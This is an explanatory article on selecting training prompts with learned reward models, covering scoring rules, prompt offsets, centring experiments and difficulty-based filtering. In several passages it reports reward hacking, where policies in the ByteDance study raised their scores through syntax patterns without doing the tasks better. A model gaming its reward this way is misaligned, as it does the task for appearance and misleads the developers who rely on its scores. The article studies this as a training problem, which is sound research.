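# Selecting training prompts with learned reward models: benefits and risks

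## Reward models, prompts and the points where prompts are selected

A prompt is an instruction or question given to a language model. Developers often have far more prompts than they can use in training, and prompt selection means choosing which ones to keep. Many developers do this with a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score. They collect several answers to a prompt, score them, and keep or drop the prompt based on the average score, the spread of the scores, or the gap between the best and the worst. This can make training cheaper, and sometimes it makes the trained model better. But reward models have errors and biases, and using their scores to select prompts lets those faults affect the training data too.

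### How scored answers train a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a passage but is a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model that correctly names the American president for 2006, then goes on to write about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar.

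Post-training turns such a model into something people can use. Lambert divides it into supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent case in full. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then ran all three kinds of post-training, each with its own data set.

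In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and hired contractors to write the answers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Good answers are slow to write. Comparing answers is often easier, and a reward model learns from comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues took 33,000 prompts and had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each; a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The usual way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

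$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and $r$ is the reward model's score. If the scores are equal, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is 50%. It rises to 73% if $y_1$ scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the response people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for one prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. This is one reason scores may not be comparable between prompts.

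Reward models predict human preferences fairly well, but far from perfectly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in the training data. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

For some tasks, the scoring can instead be done by a verifier, a program or rule that checks whether a response is correct, for instance by running submitted code against unit tests. Its scores are usually 0 or 1, and the share of responses it marks correct is the prompt's pass rate. In the ByteDance study *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined verifiers with a learned model that compares each response to a reference answer. They did this to guard against reward hacking, which means gaining a higher score without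 doing the task better. In their training runs, performance on mathematics, creative tasks and instruction following rose and then fell as the language model picked up patterns of syntax that inflated its scores. Verifiers were the most resistant to this kind of reward hacking.

Once the scores exist, reinforcement learning can use them. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, and an answer drawn from it a sampled response. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the standard goal as maximising

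$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy $\pi$ should earn a high average score over the prompts in a set $S$, minus a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model that training started with. The KL term measures the drift, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Prompt selection changes $S$, and therefore what the policy is optimised for, even when the reward model and the training method stay the same.

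The common methods differ in how they use the scores. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains another network, the value function, to estimate what score to expect. Responses that score above the estimate become more likely and those that score below it become less likely, with a cap on how much any one update can gain by changing those probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels, since the reward model supplied the feedback. Prompts for this stage are therefore easy to collect, which is partly why developers end up with too many.

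Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the value function, typically a network about as large as the policy. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the method subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.32, so the adjusted scores are roughly −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26, and the update pushes the policy away from the first two responses and towards the last two. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used a pool of about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses per question.

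Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no sampling during training. It takes a fixed collection of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and gives every response an implied score, which is higher the more the policy has come to favour that response compared with the starting model:

$$s(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

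Training then minimises $-\log \sigma(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l))$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but with scores computed from the policy's own probabilities instead of by a reward model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the starting model. A separate reward model can still help produce the pairs. In the Meta study *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 64 responses to each prompt, scored them all, and took the highest scorer as the chosen response and the lowest as the rejected one.

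### Dropping prompts, choosing responses and dropping documents

Scores like these can inform quite different decisions, which papers on data selection often discuss together. Dropping a prompt removes the question and every response to it. The Meta study describes its method as "filtering prompts entirely, not responses to those prompts".

Choosing among responses keeps the prompt and determines which of its answers the policy learns from. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tests prompt selection and response selection in separate experiments. In the first, each of 1,000 prompts has two responses, and the method picks 175 prompts to train on. In the second, each prompt has eight responses, and the method picks one pair from the eight. The same statistic can be used for both kinds of selection. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large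 Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that keeps the subset of finished responses with the greatest variance in reward, and another that uses the variance of a whole group to decide which prompts are worth training on. Of the two kinds of selection, only dropping prompts can remove a topic from the training set.

Filtering documents before pretraining is further removed from prompt selection because it involves no responses. It is usually done with a discriminator, a classifier that separates wanted from unwanted data using the text itself. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases. The DCLM project trained a classifier to separate curated text from ordinary web pages, and FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, using ratings supplied by a language model. Yu and colleagues note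 that OpenAI reduced the web text for GPT-3 from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, largely by selecting for similarity to high-quality reference text.

In these schemes, a document's score doesn't depend on the model being trained, but a prompt's score, when it comes from sampled responses, depends on the policy that wrote them and would be different with a stronger policy. Xu and colleagues point out that finer methods are more practical after pretraining because the pools are smaller and the feedback is richer. Sampling a few dozen answers to each of 100,000 prompts takes a lot of compute but is possible, while nothing comparable is practical for trillions of tokens of web text.

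### Why developers drop prompts

Developers select prompts before generating responses largely to save time. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update, so it has to generate new responses throughout training, which is slow. Gholipour and colleagues collect earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a training step. In their own runs, which had shorter answers, it took 49% for ordinary responses and 58% for long reasoning. The share depends on the workload, but generation was the largest part of the step in every case, and the policy doesn't have to generate any responses to a prompt that the developer skips in advance.

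Another reason to select prompts is that many are noisy. Yu and colleagues started from more than 250,000 prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. They removed prompts that were not in English and around 70,000 that began with the same template for an image generator. They found that many of the remaining 190,000 were still nonsensical or contained no clear question. Reading that many prompts by hand is impractical, so even a crude automatic score is attractive.

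Then there are prompts that are perfectly clear and teach nothing. Under GRPO, if every response in a group gets the same score, each score minus the mean is zero, and the prompt contributes no reward signal to the update. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these "silent groups". With a verifier their frequency is easy to work out. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, and its $G$ responses are independent, the chance that all of them pass or all of them fail is

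$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The probability that all eight responses to a prompt get the same score is under 1% at $p = 0.5$, but 43% at $p = 0.9$ and 66% at $p = 0.95$. As the policy improves, more of the pool moves into the range where most of the computation is wasted. This argument doesn't apply directly to learned reward models, which rarely give eight responses exactly the same score, but a related argument about gradients supports selecting prompts whose scores vary widely.

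Adding prompts without selecting among them is easier, but it may not improve results. Shen and colleagues expanded a set of prompts from one million to six million and saw no improvement. About 90% of the new prompts scored above the mark that meant parity with a reference answer, but on inspection many of the high-scoring responses turned out to be reward hacking. This result comes from one company's prompts and one reward system, so it doesn't prove that more prompts never help.

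### When selection happens

The simplest arrangement is to select prompts once, before training begins. The developer samples responses to every prompt from the starting model, scores them, and fixes the set. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports a pipeline that kept 53,000 of 200,000 candidates for reinforcement learning, with a filter that removed prompts whose pass rate was 0 or 1. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar filter that kept pass rates above 0 and up to 0.8, with a stricter ceiling of 0.4 where the developers wanted harder instructions. Selecting this way can require a lot of computation up front, since scoring 190,000 prompts at 64 responses each takes about 12 million responses. As *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) points out, the set also cannot adapt as the policy changes, so a prompt that was hard at the start may be trivial by the end.

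Selection can also happen between rounds of training. Ouyang and colleagues noted in 2022 that developers can repeat the later stages of their pipeline by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy. Developers can choose new prompts each time. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier system that stops at intervals, runs the current policy on the training set, and removes prompts that have become trivial or still seem too hard. Between stops, its difficulty estimates become outdated as the policy changes. Shen and colleagues selected prompts between two training runs. They used scores from the first run to find the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, added these to the original million, and trained again.

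At the other extreme, a method can select prompts at every training step. The standard example is DAPO, a 2025 relative of GRPO. It draws more prompts than it needs, has the policy answer them all, discards the groups with identical scores, and continues until the batch is full. This keeps the information fully up to date, but the policy has to generate responses that are then discarded. Newer methods therefore try to predict which prompts will be useful before the policy answers them. GRESO, which Gholipour and colleagues cover, skips prompts based on their past rewards, and needed up to 3.35 times fewer responses with no loss of quality. Past rewards become outdated, however, so the method in *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) adds a check during training that takes little compute, and the paper reports total training up to 2.3 times faster than its baselines. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*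 trains a separate difficulty estimator for the same purpose.

Nearly all of this step-by-step work was developed with verifiers and mathematics problems. The savings are real in that setting, but the verifier results can't establish how far they extend to open-ended prompts, where the only score comes from a learned reward model.

### Four prompts and three rules

A selection rule is the function that turns a prompt's scores into a decision to keep or drop it. A small invented example shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Suppose a developer has four prompts and samples four responses to each. Prompt A is a routine request, B gets some good responses and some bad ones, C is garbled, and D is a specialist question.

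| Prompt | Scores | Mean reward | Reward variance | Lowest score | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (routine) | 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.0002 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| B (mixed results) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C (garbled) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D (specialist) | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The mean reward is the average of the four scores. The reward variance is the sum of the squared distances from that mean, divided by four. The reward gap is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, where the chosen response is the best and the rejected one is the worst.

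Suppose the developer has room for two prompts. "Highest mean" keeps A and D, the prompts that the policy already answers best. "Lowest mean" keeps C and B, so one place goes to the garbled prompt and the other to a prompt that the policy sometimes gets right. "Highest variance" keeps B and D.

D only narrowly qualifies under that last rule. Its variance is a twentieth of B's and only twice C's. If one of C's better responses had scored 0.3 instead of 0.2, C's variance would have risen to about 0.007, and the developer would have kept C, the garbled prompt, and dropped D, the specialist one.

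## Scoring prompts by the quality of their answers

The simplest selection rule keeps a prompt $x$ if its mean reward $m(x)$ is above some threshold or in, say, the top 30%. The reasoning is that prompts which draw good answers are probably good. One weakness is that clear but difficult questions also draw bad answers. A less obvious one is that reward scores may not be comparable between prompts.

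### Scoring the prompt itself or its answers

Some scorers take only the prompt as input, so they need no sampled responses. A discriminator can learn to separate clear questions from junk, and a judge (a language model instructed to rate text) can score a prompt for clarity or difficulty.

Mean reward measures how well a particular policy answers. In the earlier example with four prompts, a prompt-only judge could reject the garbled prompt C, but it couldn't tell that the policy gets mixed results on B. Mean reward reflects both prompt quality and the policy's performance without separating them, so a well-written question that the policy can't answer could also have C's mean of 0.15.

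Mean reward can be partly predicted from the prompt alone. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts and averaged the scores for each prompt. They then fitted a linear model to predict the average from an embedding of the prompt (a list of numbers that represents its text). With a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the predictions explained 46–59% of the variation in mean reward on held-out prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses, and 19–34% among mathematics prompts. A predictor that uses little compute could therefore replace some of the sampling, though it is worse at ranking prompts of the same type.

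### Early filters for instruction tuning

The first well-known filters of this kind, from 2023, selected data for supervised fine-tuning. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li et al., 2023) filtered Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 5, and the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 were kept. With GPT-4 as the judge, models trained on this subset beat both models trained on all of Alpaca and models trained on 9,000 random examples. Three people also compared the larger model trained on the subset with its counterpart trained on all of Alpaca. The model trained on the subset won on 63 of 160 prompts, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

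Filtering lowered the smaller model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 40.9 to 38.8. It also removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of all examples, and Chen and colleagues blame this for the model's weaker coding.

Du, Zong and Zhang (2023), in *MoDS*, scored each instruction together with its stored answer, using the OpenAssistant reward model from the prediction experiment above instead of ChatGPT. They kept the examples that passed a single threshold for the whole data set, and an algorithm picked from these a seed set of instructions as different from one another as possible. They fine-tuned a model on the seed set and had it answer all the instructions that had passed. They then scored the new answers with the same reward model and added the instructions whose new answers scored badly. The method therefore favoured instructions whose stored answers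 scored well but which the fine-tuned model answered badly, according to the reward model.

This process kept 4,000 of 214,526 examples, and a model trained on those 4,000 beat one trained on the full set, again as judged by language models. Du and colleagues tested how much the diversity step and the step that adds badly answered instructions each contributed. They didn't test the reward threshold separately, so it is hard to know how much it helped.

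Both filters judge an instruction by one stored answer. An example in the *MoDS* paper asks for the value of 2³ + 3². The stored answer is 11, and the reward model scores it −3.09. The right answer is 17, so the low score is reasonable, but the question is fine. Sampling several new answers would avoid this particular mistake.

Later work still finds that training on a small selection can beat training on the full data, but a single quality score looks less adequate than it did in 2023. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), subsets of 10% beat the full set in nearly every evaluation, but the best selection method depended on the test. DEITA combines a score for the complexity of instructions with one for quality. IFD, which measures how little the instruction helps a model predict the answer, beat DEITA on open-ended requests but lost to it on reasoning tasks. *LASER* (2025)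 combines quality with difficulty, diversity and task type, and uses specialised scorers for tasks such as coding.

Score thresholds have also proved fragile. According to *T-SHIRT* (2025), they often select examples for superficial features of wording. A scorer can also fail by giving every example the same score. In the experiments in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025), DEITA's quality scorer gave the single-turn examples a 3, which made it nearly useless for ranking them.

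The most worrying results for users of such filters concern scale. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and then from one of 5.8 million. Four of seven methods did worse with the larger pool. IFD's average result fell from 38.7 to 35.8, below the 40.7 for random selection from the larger pool. The best method reached 50.5 by choosing examples similar to a small sample of the target task, so it measured relevance more than general quality. These results are a reason for caution about successes on pools of 50,000 or 200,000, but they don't refute the 2023 filters, because Ivison and colleagues didn't test reward models or judges.

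### The prompt offset

The problem with comparing reward scores between prompts follows from a short derivation. Take a trained reward model $r$, and make a second one by adding a constant to all the scores for each prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ is the prompt offset. It can be different for every prompt, and it can be anything: 0 for one prompt and −40 for the next. For any two responses to the same prompt,

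$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = \big[r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Both reward models therefore have the same Bradley–Terry loss and the same accuracy on any test that compares answers to the same prompt. But the mean reward becomes $m(x) + c(x)$, so a suitable choice of $c$ could put the prompts in any order of mean reward without changing the training loss.

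Suppose prompt D in the running example has an offset of −0.5. Its scores then fall from 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Prompt | Mean reward | Mean reward with D's offset | Reward variance, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (routine) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0002 |
| B (mixed results) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| C (garbled) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0025 |
| D (specialist) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.005 |

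D drops from second to third by mean score. If two prompts are selected, "highest mean" now keeps A and B instead of A and D, and "lowest mean" keeps C and D instead of C and B. "Highest variance" still keeps B and D, because subtracting the mean from each score cancels the offset. The offset also cancels in the reward gap.

Ratings on a chatbot leaderboard don't have this problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a leaderboard on which 130 models were compared 1.7 million times. On such a leaderboard, chains of comparisons link every model to every other, so only one constant remains free, and it can't affect the ranking because all the models share it. In ordinary reward-model data, each response is compared with only one other response, to the same prompt. No comparison links one prompt to another,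 so each prompt has its own free constant.

More detailed labels don't make scores comparable across prompts if they still only compare responses to the same prompt. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains on labels that record how strongly a person prefers one response, so the size of the score difference matters as well as its sign. But any offset added to both scores for a prompt still cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

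Standard benchmarks can't detect the problem either. The widely used RewardBench checks whether a reward model correctly ranks responses to the same prompt. Its scores don't reliably predict results even in reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. The benchmark introduced in that paper also compares responses within a prompt, and one of its measures rescales each prompt's scores from 0 to 1, which removes the offset.

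### Measuring selection across prompts

Prompt offsets could therefore be arbitrary. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) designed a protocol to test whether they are arbitrary in real reward models. They pool the responses to many prompts, keep a fixed fraction with the highest scores, and average the human ratings of the kept responses. They measure accuracy within prompts separately.

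The main data set was the validation part of HelpSteer, with 378 prompts and four responses to each. One person had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Selecting 30% of the responses (454 of 1,512) at random would give an average rating of 2.83, and selecting them by the human ratings would give 3.73. Six reward models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, selected responses with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, achieving 41–56% of the possible improvement over random selection.

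The researchers then removed the offsets by centring the scores. For each prompt, they generated 12 reference responses with two small language models and subtracted the references' mean score from the scores of the four candidates. Centring does not change the ranking within any prompt. It should have improved the selection if the offsets were only noise, but it made the selection worse for all six models.

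| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating, raw scores | Average rating, centred scores | Share of selection replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | Comparisons | 3.27 | 2.94 | 50% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Comparisons | 3.24 | 2.98 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 3.20 | 3.06 | 38% |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | 28% |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | 31% |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | 23% |

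The losses range from 0.07 to 0.33 points, and every confidence interval is below zero. For the first model, centring replaced half of the selected responses, which had an average rating of 3.31, with others that averaged 2.65. This lowered the overall average by half the difference, or 0.33 points. Somewhat surprisingly, the largest losses were for two models trained on comparisons, even though nothing had constrained their offsets. There are only six models, and they also differ in their training data, so little can be concluded from this pattern.

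The same pattern held at every retention level from 10% to 70%, and for two Claude models acting as judges. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried news summaries, where people had checked how much of the important content each summary contained, and prompts with instructions that a program can verify. Centring made the selection worse in 11 of these 12 further tests and made almost no difference in the other, which used ArmoRM on the summaries.

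Most of the room for improvement lay in the choice of prompts. Dividing the 454 places among prompts better, while keeping each model's ranking within prompts, could have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfect ranking within prompts would then have added at most another 0.055 points. These upper limits come from single human ratings, which are noisy, but the difference between them is large.

### How an unconstrained offset can carry information

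The experiment found that the offsets learned in training were not entirely useless. This is consistent with the derivation, which shows only that training would allow useless offsets.

A simplified reward model shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is

$$r(x,y) = a\,q(x,y) + b\,t(x)$$

where $q$ is 1 if the response answers the question and 0 if it doesn't, and $t$ is some property of the prompt alone, such as its length. When the loss subtracts one response's score from another's, $b\,t(x)$ cancels. Training therefore determines $a$ and leaves $b$ at whatever value it happened to have. The mean reward is

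$$m(x) = a\,\bar q(x) + b\,t(x)$$

where $\bar q(x)$ is the share of responses that answer the question. This first term is real information about the prompt's answers, on a scale that the model learned entirely from comparisons within prompts. The second term is arbitrary. Centring removes the second term, but it also removes most of the first, because the reference responses tend to do badly on the same prompts as the candidates.

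Real reward models are fine-tuned language models and much less tidy than this, but Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest similar explanations, which they describe as speculation. Reward models train on many prompts with few responses to each, which may favour a single scale that works for all prompts. Certain responses, such as refusals, may also score low under every prompt, which would give different prompts something in common.

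There is some evidence for each term. Across the HelpSteer prompts, the six reward models' mean scores correlated with mean human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the responses again, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The original correlations therefore seem to come from how well responses fit their prompts, as $\bar q$ would suggest, rather than from the responses' style.

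In HelpSteer2, a later data set, every reward model tested scored responses to the longer half of the prompts lower on average, although people's ratings of the same responses showed no clear difference. Demographic words in a prompt could also shift its scores arbitrarily. Another test paired every HelpSteer2 prompt with the same stock reply, so that only the prompt could affect the score. The correlation between these scores and the prompts' ordinary mean scores ranged from −0.30 to 0.40 across reward models, so a reward model evidently cannot be relied on to judge a prompt by itself.

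The researchers tested corrections short of full centring, which should help if part of the offset is arbitrary. They first subtracted a fraction of the reference mean, choosing the fraction on one half of the prompts for use on the other half. The best fraction was almost always zero. More flexible corrections also brought no clear improvement over raw scores.

### Training reward models for comparison across prompts

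A more fundamental remedy is to train the reward model on something that does constrain the offsets. Absolute ratings do. Suppose a prompt has $n$ responses with scores $r_j$ and human ratings $h_j$, and the loss is the average squared error. With $e_j = r_j - h_j$, and bars for averages over the prompt's responses, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

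The first part depends only on differences within the prompt, so an offset doesn't change it. The second part pulls the prompt's mean score towards its mean rating.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to train three versions of the same reward model. One had the full loss, one had the mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and one had no mean term at all. Everything else was the same, including 5,239 training prompts and five random seeds. They tested the versions on 1,123 new prompts, again with 30% retention. For the larger of two model sizes, with 1.7 billion parameters, the results were:

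| Target for the mean score | Accuracy within prompts | Average rating of kept responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mean rating | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Another prompt's mean rating | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The version with no mean term was the best at ranking responses within prompts, but it selected the lowest-rated set. A developer who chose between these models by within-prompt accuracy would therefore have picked the worst one for selecting prompts. The smaller model also ranked responses within prompts best with no mean term. At both sizes and in every seed, the correct means gave a better selection than either alternative.

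Even the version without a mean term did far better than random selection, which gave 2.85 on these prompts. Ranking within prompts explains only part of that improvement. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a version with no mean term on pairs from HelpSteer2 and then centred its scores. The average rating of its selection fell by 0.16 points, so the offsets were useful even though the loss did not depend on them.

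Users' reactions are another source of absolute labels. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 examples from real chatbot conversations by classifying the user's next message on a scale from 1 (rejects the answer) to 4 (explicitly satisfied). Their model estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. An offset would change these probabilities and therefore the loss, so the offset is no longer arbitrary.

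But it inherits any faults in the labels. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a request, which teaches the model that good refusals are bad answers. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such labels. With these corrections, the smaller of their two models preferred the correct refusal in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them. In the HelpSteer test, their larger model selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, no better than the six ordinary reward models.

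A third approach also uses comparisons, but allows them between responses to different prompts. If a person compares a response to prompt $x_1$ with a response to prompt $x_2$, the loss contains $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$. With enough such comparisons, only one constant for the whole data set would remain undetermined. Sun and colleagues argue that there is no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. In practice, though, it isn't obvious how people should compare responses to very different prompts, such as a poem and a proof.

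### From pooled responses to whole prompts

The HelpSteer experiments select individual responses, so a prompt can contribute from zero to four of them. The derivation also applies directly to selecting whole prompts, because an offset shifts a prompt's mean score by exactly the size of the offset. Centring is even worse for selecting prompts, because subtracting the mean score of each prompt's own responses would make every prompt's mean zero and leave no way to rank them.

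One of the corrections Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried comes close to whole-prompt selection. It was a predictor that used only prompt-level information, so it gave all of a prompt's responses the same value. Its selections had average ratings of 3.02 to 3.15, clearly better than random selection at 2.83 but worse than raw scores, which can also pick the best responses within a prompt.

A prompt's mean score from a reward model predicts the quality of *other* answers to it much better on some datasets than on others. The researchers compared the mean score of half of each prompt's responses with the mean human rating of the other half. On HelpSteer the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31, not far below the 0.38 between the human ratings of the two halves. On HelpSteer2 it was about zero, but the human ratings there showed no consistent differences between prompts for the scores to predict. The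 results on Reddit posts are more worrying, because readers' votes on the two halves correlated at 0.54, while the reward models' scores correlated with votes at only 0.00 to 0.09. Votes partly measure how many people saw a post, which may explain some of the failure.

Fixed thresholds also transfer badly. A threshold that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. Keeping a top fraction at least controls the number of prompts, although some of the highest means will be partly due to luck and would fall if the policy answered again.

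The quality of the selected answers matters directly in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the model may have little left to learn from a prompt whose answers already score highly.

### Effect on the trained policy

Better ratings for the selected data would matter most if they led to better models, but the one direct test of this found no effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training data twice, keeping 30% by raw score and 30% by centred score. Slightly less than half of each set also appeared in the other (a Jaccard index of 0.30). They then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on each set with DPO.

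Neither of two judges detectably preferred one policy to the other. The split was 51 to 49 in both cases, with confidence intervals that included an even split. But the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the filters. The policies won only 50–51% of comparisons against the model they started from, so training had changed little that the judges could detect. The judges were also unreliable, and in one version of the experiment they gave the same verdict with the two answers in either order on at most 27% of prompts.

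## Average reward as a measure of difficulty

A low mean reward could identify the prompts a policy can learn the most from, or those it can't learn anything from. Experiments published in 2025 support both ideas. Shen and colleagues at ByteDance improved their model by adding the lowest-scoring prompts from a large new pool, while Xiao, Kim and colleagues improved theirs by removing the lowest-scoring prompts (*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*).

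Xiao and colleagues use the mean reward across responses to a prompt to measure its difficulty, with a lower mean indicating a harder prompt. They computed it for more than 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set of varied instructions. They chose 10 responses per prompt because the means had almost the same distribution with 10 as with 20. To support this choice, they also cite a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a p-value below 0.05, but a low p-value in that test is evidence that the two distributions differ.

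### Four reasons for a low mean

A prompt's average reward can be low because the task is hard, the prompt is garbled, the policy is weak, or the reward model adds a negative offset to the scores for that prompt. Training can help with a hard task or a weak policy, but no response to a garbled prompt is worth learning, and the offset carries no information about the policy.

Two checks would separate some of these cases. If a stronger model answers the same prompt and the mean reward rises, the prompt was answerable. If a reward model trained on other data ranks the prompt much higher, the first reward model probably scored it too low. Xiao and colleagues made broad comparisons of both kinds. Difficulty rankings had a rank correlation of 0.68 between two policies and 0.72 between two reward models. Of the roughly 15,000 prompts in each reward model's hardest quarter, more than 9,400 were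 the same, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance.

Low average rewards therefore don't depend mainly on the choice of policy or reward model. But a garbled prompt would score low with any policy and reward model, and reward models can share a bias, such as the lower scores for long prompts in HelpSteer2.

Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of 800 prompts, 200 from each quarter. They sorted its ratings into four bins, which matched the quarters in more than 85% of cases. That is surprisingly high, given that the two reward models shared only about 62% of their hardest quarter. A judge may call a confusing prompt difficult, so this test can't distinguish hard tasks from garbled ones. The problem may be small in UltraFeedback, which is fairly clean, but it would be larger in a collection like WildChat, where many prompts contain no clear question.

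### Adding the lowest-scoring prompts

Shen and colleagues at ByteDance developed Pre-PPO in response to a failed expansion from one million training prompts to six million. Test scores in the expanded run peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

For reasoning tasks, the reference answer used for scoring is a known correct answer. For other tasks, such as creative writing, it is the best of several responses from the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The policy scored above parity on about 90% of the new prompts, but much of its apparent lead over these references was reward hacking, which became more frequent and severe as the scores rose.

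So when Shen and colleagues trained again, they added only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about 500,000, to the original million. They first normalised the scores within each domain, because mathematics and creative writing have different score distributions and a single threshold would have favoured lower-scoring domains.

On the harder of two test sets, the larger model (about 150 billion parameters) scored 35.1 overall, compared with 34.0 for the same model trained on the original million. Science and mathematics rose from 28.0 to 30.8 and logical reasoning from 29.5 to 31.3, while instruction following fell from 36.3 to 35.9. With the smaller model (about 25 billion parameters), the two runs were level until step 2,000, after which the baseline stalled and the Pre-PPO run kept improving until step 4,000.

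Performance dropped noticeably when Shen and colleagues kept the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of the lowest 10%. They ran this test only on the smaller model, which had also supplied the scores for the selection.

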